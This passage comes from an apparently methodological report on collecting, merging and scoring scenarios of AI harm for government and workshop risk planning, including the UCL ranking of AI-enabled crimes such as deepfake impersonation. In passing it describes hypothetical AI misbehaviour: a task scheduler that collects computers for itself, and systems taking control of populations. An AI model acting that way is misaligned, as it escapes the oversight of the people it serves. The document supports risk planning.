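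So one part of the government considered loss of control plausible within four years, while another published a list of emergencies that apparently had no entry for it. The first document helps officials test policies, and the second helps emergency planners prepare. Still, a hospital manager who reads only the register would not learn that anyone in government was thinking about the problem. The distinction between chronic and acute risks may not last. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government announced in October that it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, which are acute risks by the register's definition.

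### The trouble with one scenario per risk

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the British method in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom*, published in July 2024. It concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza and relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They had also thought more about coping with the effects of a widespread disease than about stopping its spread. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, including long-term risks and combinations of risks, and giving more weight to prevention.

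The planners guessed wrong, but any scenario detailed enough to plan with has to settle questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as how a disease spreads and how soon people show symptoms. The plan then depends on those answers and may be of little use against an equally bad disease that behaves differently. Likewise, an AI plan built entirely around a hostile state using AI for a cyberattack might be of little use if the trouble came from a company's own software.

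In practice the government has kept the reasonable worst-case scenario and supplemented it. The 2026 pandemic entry concerns "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and the guide warns that the share of people falling ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%. The register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen acute ones.

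Some of this predates the Inquiry's report, since the 2023 method already allowed extra scenarios for a risk if their effects, or the planning they required, would be substantially different. Even so, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the 2023 pandemic figures still looked anchored to influenza and were probably too low. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government said that a lead department would continue to handle each risk, with a stronger role for the Cabinet Office. The department that writes a scenario therefore remains the one that plans for it, which makes outside challenge more important.

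### Rules and horizons compared

| Exercise | What it admits | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona workshop, 2017 | Harm from technology that exists or appears possible | 5 to 25 years |
| Oxford workshop, 2017 | Deliberate attacks using AI that exists, at least as a demonstration, or is plausible soon | Up to 5 years |
| London crime workshop, 2019 | Crimes that AI could enable | 15 years |
| Delphi study, 2025 survey | Harm within 24 fixed categories of risk | 5 years |
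| National Risk Register, 2026 | The worst plausible version of an acute event with national impact | 5 years, or 2 for malicious acts |
| AI Scenarios 2030, published 2026 | Plausible futures that differ on a few major uncertainties | To 2030 |

The Oxford workshop in February 2017 considered technology available within five years, while the Arizona workshop that month asked for scenarios set at least five years ahead. A reader who doesn't know this might mistake differences between their lists for disagreement about AI.

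Saeri and colleagues chose five years for the Delphi study because they wanted a period short enough for experts to reason from trends they could already observe, but long enough to allow for a sudden jump in what AI can do or how widely people use it. The first questionnaire went out in September 2025, so the period ends in September 2030.

The study did not collect individual scenarios, so it had no test of whether they were realistic. Instead, for each category of risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The study acknowledges that each expert could imagine a different route to catastrophe. This method avoids arguments about which scenarios to include, but an average of the answers combines judgements about different events.

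### From $10 billion to $100 billion

With no test for scenarios, the definition of each level of harm had to serve as the limit. In the first version of the scale, a financial loss above $10 billion counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues tested the scale with six experts, who explained their thinking aloud. The pilot showed that the threshold was too low. Estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded $10 billion, and research on global catastrophes tended to use thresholds of $100 billion or more. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion.

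The researchers did not change the next level down, "severe," which covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic losses start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down. The researchers point out this gap themselves.

Even the higher figure looks low beside the other thresholds. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas rich countries usually value preventing a death in the millions of dollars when they assess safety rules. The original threshold implied $10,000, so the change was in the right direction, but a scenario can still count as "catastrophic" much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

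Whether an expert sees a catastrophe also depends on whether they add up losses over time. Losses of $20 billion a year reach $100 billion after five years, but an expert who pictures a single event will not count that total.

### The arithmetic of horizons

Suppose that a harmful event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

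P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 4.9% chance of happening within five years, 14% within 15 years and 22% within 25 years. An expert asked about the same danger in the Delphi study, the London workshop and the Arizona workshop could therefore have truthfully given three different answers.

Comparing probabilities over different periods can reverse a ranking. For example, one panel might give a blackout an 8% chance over five years, while another gives a market crash a 15% chance over 15 years. At a constant rate, the blackout is more likely, with a yearly chance of about 1.7% compared with 1.1% for the crash, even though the crash's original figure is almost twice as high. Over the same 15 years, the chance of a blackout would be 22%.

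Britain's register has a mild form of this problem, because officials plot the likelihood of malicious acts over two years on the same chart as the likelihood of accidents and floods over five. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. At the same yearly rate, its chance over five years would be almost 10%, which scores 4. A malicious act needs a yearly chance of about 2.5% to score 4, while an accident needs only 1%. The shorter period makes sense for threats that change quickly, but it makes attacks look less likely relative to floods than they would if both were measured over the same period.

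A longer horizon changes which scenarios are possible as well as how likely they are. A scenario that takes 20 years to unfold has no chance in a survey that looks only five years ahead. The last stage of the medical adviser story is an example.

### When the yearly chance changes

The formula above only works if the yearly chance stays the same, which is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Suppose an attack is very difficult today, with a 0.1% chance this year, and better AI doubles that chance every year. The total over five years is about 3%. Assuming a constant rate would extend that to 6% over ten years, but the actual total would be 72%, because nearly all the risk falls in the second half of the decade. The doubling can't continue indefinitely (the yearly chance would pass 100% in the eleventh year), but it doesn't have to last long to make the constant-rate estimate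 badly wrong.

The opposite error is also possible. If an attack has a 1% chance this year and better defences halve that chance every year, the total over 25 years is about 2%, not the 22% it would be if the chance stayed at 1% a year. A workshop that asked only about the distant future would make this risk look worse than it is, because most of the danger comes in the first two years.

Even within AI, abilities can improve at very different speeds. Brundage and colleagues noted that the best image-recognition systems went from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly five years, passing the human benchmark of 95%, while much of robotics had changed far less. The whole improvement in image recognition would fit within one five-year horizon, so a single yearly rate for a harm that depended on this ability would have been wrong at the beginning of that period, the end or both.

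If an attack requires an ability that does not yet exist, its yearly chance is zero until the ability arrives and may be substantial straight afterwards. Two of the five British scenarios for 2030 include a major change in AI's abilities in 2029. A horizon ending in 2028 would miss both changes, and one ending in 2030 would include only the first year or two of their effects. In such cases, experts asked about harm are largely estimating when the ability will arrive.

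A workshop can reduce the problem by asking experts for the chance of a scenario in each of several periods, such as the next two years, the three after that and the following ten. This takes more of their time, but it shows whether they expect a risk to grow, which nobody can work out from a single figure for the whole horizon.

### Plausible or probable?

Scenario planners have argued for decades about whether a scenario should have to be probable or merely plausible. *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) reviewed how planners had used the two ideas to judge scenarios, and treated both as contested. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects which scenarios get on to a list.

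Those who prefer plausibility point out that a detailed story about the future almost never comes true in full. Even a sensible scenario has a probability close to zero, so a low probability is little indication of its value. A low probability also gives busy people an excuse to ignore a scenario, even though worst-case workshops exist to examine what people would otherwise ignore.

Those who want experts to estimate probabilities reply that "implausible" usually means "very unlikely", but without a number that anyone could challenge. Someone with a limited budget also has to decide which scenarios to spend it on. If the experts refuse to supply probabilities, that person will make them up, probably with less knowledge.

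After the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, climate researchers disagreed about whether to include them. Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* that users needed experts' estimates of likelihood because they would otherwise supply their own. Grübler and Nakićenović (2001) replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* that future emissions depend on human choices, so their probabilities would not have the same basis as those natural scientists get from repeated measurements. Both points apply to AI. Its dangers depend heavily on what companies and governments decide to do, but governments still need some estimate of likelihood to set budgets.

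For the British register, officials first choose a plausible scenario and only then estimate its likelihood. That order seems right for workshops too. If organisers admit an improbable entry and give it a low probability, someone can raise the number later when the evidence changes, whereas nobody re-examines an entry that was rejected.

Plausibility is also a flawed test, because familiar events seem more plausible than unfamiliar ones. An influenza pandemic, for example, was easy to imagine because there had already been several. Strict entry rules make this bias worse. If organisers require a precedent, a working demonstration or a well-supported probability, they will tend to exclude harms that have never occurred, and they may not discover the mistake until such a harm occurs.

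Loose rules, on the other hand, let in scenarios that nobody can assess. One possibility in Arizona's democracy entry was that AI systems might come to control whole populations on their own. This might happen, but without an account of how, a blue team has no specific step to prevent and an expert has nothing definite to estimate. Such entries also use up the panel's time.

How strict the criteria for including a scenario should be depends on what the list is for. A government that buys stockpiles and trains rescue teams for every scenario needs strict criteria, because each one is expensive to prepare for. A workshop risks only an hour or two of discussion on a bad scenario, so it can be more lenient, provided that somebody asks for any steps missing from the scenario. Organisers can also keep the scenarios they reject, note why, and reconsider them when the technology has advanced.

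## Collecting scenarios and reducing them to a shortlist

Rules about realism and time can only filter scenarios that somebody has already proposed, so the shortlist depends a good deal on how the organisers ask for scenarios. They can ask people to write entries at home, think aloud together, take part in a storytelling exercise, or go through a system's properties one at a time. They usually collect more entries than the panels have time for. The Arizona workshop, for example, had time for only six topics.

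### Written submissions

The simplest method is to send participants the entry rules and ask each of them to write down a few scenarios before the meeting. The resulting descriptions are short and uneven in quality. The Arizona organisers collected scenarios this way, but the submissions are not public. A similar exercise in bioengineering is much better documented. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes how 27 specialists from Britain and the United States looked for developments that could have a large effect on society worldwide. Each participant consulted colleagues and then submitted two to five short summaries.

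Entries written separately tend to differ in scale. "Regulation of bioengineering" contains dozens of narrower issues, so it usually scores higher than any one of them, but it is too vague to inform a decision. To keep the entries comparable, the organisers circulated one example at five levels of detail. The broadest was dual-use research, which people can use for good or for harm. The narrowest was a single American symposium about pausing "gain of function" experiments, which give an organism new abilities. The organisers asked for entries near the middle level, such as the changing regulation of those experiments.

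The same guidance would suit an AI workshop. "AI-assisted crime" is too broad for a panel to discuss, and "a cloned voice fools one bank clerk in Leeds" is too narrow. "Criminals use cloned voices to get past banks' telephone checks" is about right.

### Brainstorming aloud

Live brainstorming needs only a question, a room and somebody to take notes, and it produces a long list of brief suggestions. Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularised the usual rules, under which participants produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and don't criticise. In a 1957 book, he claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

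A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block tested this and found roughly the reverse. They compared groups of four with *nominal groups*, each made up of four people who worked separately. They then pooled each nominal group's ideas, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviews 22 earlier experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of only two people.

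Diehl and Stroebe then tried to find out why. They gave 48 teenage boys in Tübingen, Germany, 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some boys expected the researchers to assess their individual output, which should have discouraged them from leaving the work to others. Among these boys, four working alone produced 84 different ideas between them, and four working together produced 32. When the boys expected only a joint assessment, the figures were 65 and 24. Leaving the work to others therefore explained little of the gap. Ideas from the boys who worked alone were no better on average, but because there were so many more of them, they included more good ones (13 against 3 under individual assessment).

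Fear of criticism reduced output but did not explain the gap either. Students who worked alone produced about 46 ideas on economic growth when nobody was assessing them. Those who expected classmates to evaluate their ideas produced 24, and those who expected judges to do so produced 29. This is a good reason to keep names off written entries and to avoid presenting a call for scenarios as a contest.

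The main cause was waiting for a turn. In the last experiment, 60 students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group of four was speaking, and could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together round a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear the others | 38 |
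| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but free to ignore them | 103 |
| Working alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to take turns cut output by more than half, even for people who could not hear anyone else. They had enough time, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups round a table. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, suspected that having to wait before expressing an idea disrupts the search for the next one, and they simulated such delays for people working at computer terminals. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, confirms that waiting interferes with thinking. It also reports evidence that other people's ideas can prompt new ones, so sharing could be useful if nobody had to wait.

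Diehl and Stroebe's first and last experiments had only three groups per condition, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction of the effect is much more certain. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, an overview of their work and later studies, calls the evidence that groups produce fewer ideas, and fewer good ones, overwhelming.

It is less clear how far this applies to scenarios. A suggestion for reducing unemployment can take one sentence, but a scenario needs a chain of events that may cross several fields. A lawyer, for example, may notice that an engineer's third step is illegal. Groups may therefore be better at fixing scenarios than at thinking of them. A sensible order is to collect entries privately, circulate them all without names, and invite written additions before anyone meets.

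### Threatcasting

In May 2017, less than three months after the Origins Project's workshop, Arizona State University hosted a different exercise on harmful AI in partnership with the Army Cyber Institute, a research unit at the US Military Academy at West Point. They used *threatcasting*, in which small groups write stories about threats ten years ahead and then work out how to prevent them. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta et al., 2017) reports that 47 participants from the armed forces, government, universities and industry wrote 22 of these stories in two days.

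Participants worked from six talks, on subjects including the economics of future threats, intelligence gathering and whether people could lose control of AI. In assigned groups of three or four, they took notes on one talk per group, listed its main points, and considered what each point implied for the future and whether that was good or bad. The organisers combined the groups' responses into numbered lists.

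Each group then rolled 20-sided dice to select one point from each talk, and had to set its story in the world those points described. The organisers used dice because people otherwise choose "easy" points that fit the future they already expect. The group invented a person in that world, with a family, a job and a home, and decided what happened to them. Next it went through the same event from the adversary's side and asked what obstacles, technology and training would be involved.

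Finally, the groups did *backcasting*, working backwards from the imagined future to the present. They listed *gates*, actions that defenders could take along the way, and *flags*, events outside the defenders' control that would show the threat was getting closer. They also set out what should be done in the next four years and in the four years after that. After the workshop, the organisers looked for patterns in the completed workbooks and grouped the results into three areas: the use of AI to spy on people and coerce them, the secret production of AI weapons, and careless destabilisation of national security.

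In one story, a Nigerian mother loses her baby to sickle cell disease and discovers that the AI doctors everyone trusts are much worse than people think. In another, a Houston bin lorry driver sits in a self-driving lorry, ready to press a stop button. He expects to lose his job within six months and starts to wonder what it would take to make the system fail.

Rolling dice is an easy way to get people away from their favourite scenarios, and naming a victim makes it harder to skip over how the harm happens. But a random combination is no more likely to be severe than any other, and the bin lorry story probably would not count as a worst case. Random selection also covers very few of the possible combinations, since six lists of 20 points each would produce 64 million. Organisers looking for the worst outcomes could keep the dice and set a minimum level of harm.

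### Searching from a list of properties

The methods so far depend on what people happen to think of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a catalogue of properties that an AI system might have, called *aspects*, which it sorts into four categories. *Capabilities* are the things a system can do, such as planning. *Domain knowledge* is the information it has about particular fields, and *affordances* are the opportunities its surroundings give it, such as access to other software. *Impact domains* are the parts of society or the natural world where harm could occur.

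An assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time and asks what could go wrong if it were as strong as possible while everything else stayed the same. The assessor considers harm from the system doing something very well and from it making mistakes, then looks for aspects that are worse in combination. The assessor describes each danger as a pathway from the system to the people it hurts, and can trace that pathway forwards from an aspect or backwards from a type of harm.

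The task scheduler from the Arizona workshop shows how this might work. One of its affordances is the power to decide which computers run which tasks. If that power were complete, a competent scheduler could collect machines for itself, and an incompetent one could leave a hospital's urgent task at the back of the queue. The power becomes more dangerous when combined with another aspect, the scheduler's ability to create its own learning tasks. An assessor could also work backwards, starting with a hospital whose computers have stopped and asking which aspects could have caused the failure. The search would probably find both the Arizona scenario and the hospital scenario, which is not in the Arizona programme.

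Assessors estimate the severity and likelihood of each pathway in broad bands and record their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Jackson and colleagues consider this method robust and defensible, and contrast it with methods that start from pre-selected scenarios or commonly discussed attacks. Their view is not entirely independent, since Wisakanto is one of them.

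A catalogue makes gaps visible. Assessors can see that nobody has written anything beside "knowledge of chemistry", for example, but they can't tell what is missing from a pile of voluntary submissions. The catalogue can still lack a category, though, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty aspects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use the catalogue to sample the possibilities rather than list them all. They also chose breadth over depth, arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The method works best on a particular system that assessors can examine, whereas participants in a workshop about 2040 have to guess the aspects first.

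Organisers could also ask a language model for scenarios. The experiments on brainstorming suggest pooling the model's entries with the experts' entries, removing duplicates, and having people rate the rest without knowing who or what wrote them. Organisers would then judge the model by how many good scenarios it added that no expert had submitted. The total number of entries would mean little, because a model can produce hundreds of versions of one idea.

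### Who reduces the pile

Someone has to merge near-duplicate scenarios, remove those that break the rules and choose among the rest, as with the nineteen entries for the school trip.

In Arizona, the organisers shortlisted the scenarios themselves and added ideas of their own. This approach is quick, and organisers who know the field can keep a promising scenario even if it is badly written. But participants can't tell why their scenarios were dropped, and organisers who contribute scenarios have to judge their own ideas against other people's.

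In the bioengineering project, participants made most of these decisions. The project was a *horizon scan*, which *Trouble on the horizon* defines as a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are absent from current research or only at its margins. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 entries. They removed the authors' names and asked every participant to score every entry from 1 to 1,000. The score reflected how plausible and new the issue was, and how much it might affect society over roughly the next 20 years. Participants also noted whether they had heard of each issue before.

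People use such scales differently, so Wintle and colleagues converted each score *x* into a standardised score *z*:

z = (x − m) / s

Here *m* is the average of all the scores that one participant gave, and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out those scores are. Suppose two teachers score the dangers of the beach trip. Ann gives the tide 900, the allergic reaction 800 and the coach crash 700. Ben ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 100, 500 and 900. On raw averages, the crash beats the tide by 800 to 500, only because Ben used more of the scale. With standardised scores, the two opinions cancel out and all three dangers tie. But standardising also removes real differences in how worried people are. If Ann thinks everything on the list is dangerous and Ben thinks almost none of it is, their *z* scores will not show that difference.

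In response to participants' comments, the organisers split one entry in two and merged two pairs. Before the low-scoring entries were dropped, anyone could save an entry they wanted to discuss, and participants saved two. One more entry was added later, bringing the total to 34. Two or three participants then investigated each entry. They were generally not experts on the subject and had not proposed the entry themselves, so people other than the proposer also came to the meeting prepared.

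The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed all 34 entries and scored them again in private. The participants then made two changes to the 20 highest-scoring entries. They decided that one was an example of another and merged them, which let in the entry in 21st place. They also voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces" with an entry that had scored slightly lower, because they thought the topic was outside biological engineering. They had already scored that entry twice and discussed it once, and screening for scope at the beginning would have freed its place for another entry.

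In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with a few changes and a more international group, from 13 countries.

| Stage | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Issues discussed at the workshop | 34 | 41 |
| Issues on the final list | 20 | 20 |

In both scans, about half the long list reached the discussion. The two final lists differ substantially, which Kemp and colleagues attribute to more varied participants, better methods, a broader definition of bioengineering and changes in the research. Because these all changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. To show that horizon scanning works, Kemp and colleagues point out that conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice. They picked these successes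 afterwards, so the examples don't show how often such scans are right.

Organisers of a worst-case workshop could adopt most of this procedure, but they should drop novelty from the scoring, since plausibility and severity are enough for a worst-case list. A horizon scan gives higher scores to novel scenarios, so a severe danger that everyone already knows about gets a low score.

They should also keep the option of saving an entry from being cut. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports that people who choose among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. That research was about ideas in general, but if people judge scenarios the same way, they will tend to drop the strange ones, including some that the workshop may have been held to find.

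### How merging changes the result

Merging scenarios can affect which ones a panel discusses. Suppose a workshop has 20 participants and four scenarios, but only has time to discuss two. Each participant votes for the scenario that worries them most and scores all four for severity out of 10.

| Scenario | Votes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A forged video of a president declares war | 4 | 8.2 |
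| A cloned voice of a president orders an attack | 4 | 8.0 |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down the power grid | 7 | 7.6 |
| Trading software crashes the stock market | 5 | 7.1 |

The same 20 people produce a shortlist of the power grid and the stock market if the organisers go by votes, but the video and the voice if they go by average scores. Those who worry most about forgery split their eight votes between the video and the voice, which are similar, so neither gets through. With scores, they can rate both entries highly, so both do well and take the two places.

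Now suppose the organisers merge them into "a forged message from a president starts a war". If the new entry keeps all eight votes and a score of about 8, it comes first by either method, with the power grid second. The stock market loses the place it would have won on votes, and the power grid gains one it would have missed on scores, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

Keeping similar scenarios separate affects the result, just as merging them does. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery's team compiled, has many overlapping entries. A vote on that list would penalise popular subjects by splitting their support across several entries, and a ranking by score could fill the top places with versions of one idea.

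Organisers can merge two scenarios if the same precautions would stop both. For example, if a president's staff confirmed every order through a second channel, they could catch both a forged video and a cloned voice, so those entries can be merged. If one of the messages went straight to the public, it would need a different remedy, and the entries should stay separate. Organisers should merge entries before anyone votes or scores, and keep the original texts so that a panel can see what each combined entry covers. They could also record how many people proposed the same scenario, which is weak evidence that it matters, and weaker if those people had discussed it beforehand.

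### The most severe or the most varied

Even after merging, the most severe scenarios may resemble one another, and each discussion of a similar scenario produces fewer new ideas. Suppose a panel on the worst scenario would come up with ten useful precautions. A panel on the second worst would come up with nine, but eight would be the same as the first panel's. A panel on the third, which is milder, would come up with only five, all new. Discussing the two worst scenarios would give 11 different precautions, while discussing the first and third would give 15.

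If a workshop aims to discover neglected precautions, this favours a varied shortlist. The argument is weaker if the scenarios differ greatly in scale. If the two worst scenarios could each kill millions and the third would close an airport for a day, one extra precaution against the worst two may be worth more than five against the third.

Selecting for variety also requires someone to draw up categories, and each category gets a place on the shortlist even if its best scenario is poor. The six areas at the Arizona workshop covered a wide range, but as a result the session on financial markets started with hardly any story. A reasonable compromise is to fill most places by severity and keep one or two for scenarios unlike the rest.

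### Voting on remedies at Oxford

The Oxford workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* used its vote for a different purpose. The workshop, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", took place on 19 and 20 February 2017, a few days before the Arizona meeting. Shahar Avin chaired it with Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 36 listed participants included Jaan Tallinn, one of the Arizona organisers. They met under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

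The first morning consisted of talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon, participants split into smaller groups to discuss areas of security and possible scenarios, then met in groups again to discuss defences. On the second day, some participants returned to plan next steps. They voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, so that the report could concentrate on those.

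Brundage and colleagues wrote the report from notes of the discussions and their own research, and sent a draft to all the participants and some outside experts. They don't describe any vote on the scenarios, and they present those they included as illustrations. A scenario's inclusion therefore doesn't mean the workshop thought it was worse than the alternatives.

In a vote on countermeasures, people who disagree about which attack is most likely can still support a measure that would help against several, and readers can see from the result what to do next. But the word "tractable" encourages voters to focus on problems that have solutions. A severe threat with no promising defence gets no votes, even though it may need research more than any other. The organisers could have reduced this problem by also asking which scenarios still had no adequate defence.

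## Scoring and ranking the scenarios

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on AI and crime whose organisers turned the participants' judgements into a ranking. Nobody at the Arizona workshop seems to have ranked its scenarios, and the Oxford vote was about remedies. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) explains how the UCL ranking was made. The 31 delegates came from universities (14), the public sector (10) and companies (7), and their employers included the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. They concentrated on crimes that AI could make possible within 15 years.

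Before the workshop, the organisers collected examples of crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, which they treated as a sign of what worries people. They presented these in four sessions, on prediction, fake content, surveillance and autonomous machines. After each briefing, the delegates split into mixed groups of four to six and rated the crimes presented, along with any they had thought of themselves.

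### Sorting crimes on a grid

Each group judged the crimes on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Harm | The crime does a lot of damage to victims or society, including by spreading terror |
| Criminal profit | The criminals get what they want, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation |
| Achievability | The necessary technology and data are within a criminal's reach |
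| Defeatability | The crime is hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable |

The last name is confusing, because a crime with high "defeatability" is difficult to defeat.

The groups rated each dimension separately. When they rated harm, they had to assume that the crime succeeded. Otherwise, a difficult crime would have lost points twice, once for difficulty and again for harm.

The groups rated the crimes using a simple form of *Q-sorting*, in which people rank items by placing them in a grid with a fixed number of places. Each group had a separate grid for each dimension and wrote the names of the crimes on sticky notes. Each grid had 16 places in seven columns, which the organisers later scored from −3 to +3.

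| Column score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A group could rearrange its notes whenever a new crime came up. Scoring the crimes this way is quicker than putting all 16 in strict order, because people concentrate on the extremes and don't have to decide whether the eighth crime is slightly worse than the ninth. It also prevents a group from rating everything as very serious, since only one crime can score +3.

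For the same reason, the scores are only relative. If the school sorted 16 minor mishaps at the beach, such as a lost sock, one would have to get +3 for harm, and if it sorted 16 ways for a pupil to die, one would have to get −3. A score of 0 means that an item is in the middle of the list, not that it is harmless, and adding a terrible item can push another one down a column without making it any safer. Nobody can tell from these scores whether AI crime is a serious problem, or whether a crime on London's grid is worse than one on another workshop's grid.

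### The minimum rule

After the workshop, the organisers merged crimes they considered similar enough, such as drone swarms and autonomous attack drones, and averaged the groups' scores. They then standardised the averages within each dimension, so that all four dimensions had the same spread. As a side effect, a dimension on which the groups disagreed counts as much as one on which they agreed. If the groups disagree about profit, for example, their high and low scores cancel out and the averages end up close to zero, but standardising spreads them out again.

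The organisers combined the four results into one score *S* for each crime:

S = min(a + d, h + p)

Caldwell and colleagues treated achievability plus defeatability (*a* + *d*) as a measure of how likely a crime was to succeed, and harm plus profit (*h* + *p*) as a measure of how bad it would be. The score is the lower of the two sums, so a crime needs high values for both to rank near the top.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as two invented crimes with raw column scores show.

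| | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | h + p | a + d | Plain sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime X | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Crime Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Scenario X might be an attack that shuts down a stock exchange but needs skills few criminals have, while scenario Y might be a fairly ordinary fraud. Adding up all four scores puts X first, by 4 to 3, but the minimum rule puts Y first, by 1 to −1.

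Under the minimum rule, making X worse has no effect on its rank. If its profit rose to 3, its score would still be −1, but if it became one step easier to carry out, its score would rise to 0. The score of any severe but difficult crime therefore depends entirely on the estimate of its difficulty, which may be what experts know least about.

A police force deciding what to prepare for this year might want a rule like this. It suits a worst-case workshop less well, because many of the outcomes such a workshop exists to examine are both severe and difficult to bring about. Under the minimum rule, an enormous harm can never make up for a low probability, as it could if organisers multiplied probability by damage.

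One example from London is "market bombing", in which criminals use AI trading to damage a market or a currency. Delegates rated it high for harm and profit but low for achievability, because simulating a market is extremely hard and trading on that scale is expensive. It finished in the middle group. If better AI made the simulation easier, the crime would rank higher without becoming more harmful, so organisers would need to repeat the exercise as the technology changed.

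Within each pair, however, a high score can make up for a low one. Delegates thought that terrorists could easily use driverless cars as weapons, but that barriers and traffic restrictions would stop such attacks fairly easily. The high first score offset the low second one, and the crime reached the top group. If the organisers had ranked crimes by the lowest of their four scores, it would probably have placed much lower.

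Terrorism also has an advantage on harm (*h*) and profit (*p*), because a terrorist's "profit" is the harm itself and the same damage raises both scores. An embezzler's profit is money, which may be large even if the harm is modest. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledged that profit and harm mean slightly different things for these two kinds of crime, and that they were unsure how to weight the four dimensions. They described their combined score as only broadly indicative.

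### What came top in London

Six crimes made up the group of highest concern.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating people with fake audio or video | High | Fairly high | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Phishing messages tailored to each victim | Just above average | High | High | High |
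| Disrupting systems that AI controls | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| Fake news written by AI | Above average | Below average | High | Above average |

Impersonation ranked first overall. Delegates imagined criminals posing as somebody's child on a video call to ask for money, or faking a politician's words. They doubted that software could reliably detect such fakes in the long run, so people might have to stop trusting what they see and hear, which would be a harm in itself.

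Forgery of art and music came last. The low group also contained AI-assisted stalking and "burglar bots", small robots that climb in through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch the keys. Caldwell and colleagues explained that stalking scored low for harm because each case affects one person, not because it does little damage. Delegates tended to give more weight to crimes that could reach many people at once. A reader most concerned with the worst harm to an individual would need a different ranking.

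The number of crimes in the ranking is unclear. The paper's abstract mentions 18 categories, while UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), mentions 20. The paper itself describes six crimes of high concern, eight of medium and six of low, which also comes to 20. A grid had 16 places, too few for either number. If each group used one grid per dimension throughout, as the description suggests, no group compared all the crimes directly, and some averages come from fewer groups than others.

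The number of groups is also inconsistent, given as six in the text and five in the caption to the results. Five groups of at most six people would have left out one of the 31 delegates, so six groups seems more likely. With so few groups, one unusual opinion could easily have moved a crime up or down a place. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly advised readers to treat crimes in the same column of the final chart as similarly concerning.

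They also suggested using the scores to compare harm with difficulty of defeat, since money might go furthest on crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to stop. By that standard, attack drones look like a good place to start, even though they are only in the middle group of the main ranking. Delegates thought drones could do a lot of harm but that physical barriers would often stop them.

### Problems with likelihood-and-impact matrices

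A more common way to rank dangers is a *risk matrix*, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown by a traffic-light colour. Britain's National Risk Register uses one, and the school did much the same when it scored its three scenarios from 1 to 5. Matrices are quick to fill in and easy to read. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of petroleum engineering papers published since 2000, found 68 that recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one in use.

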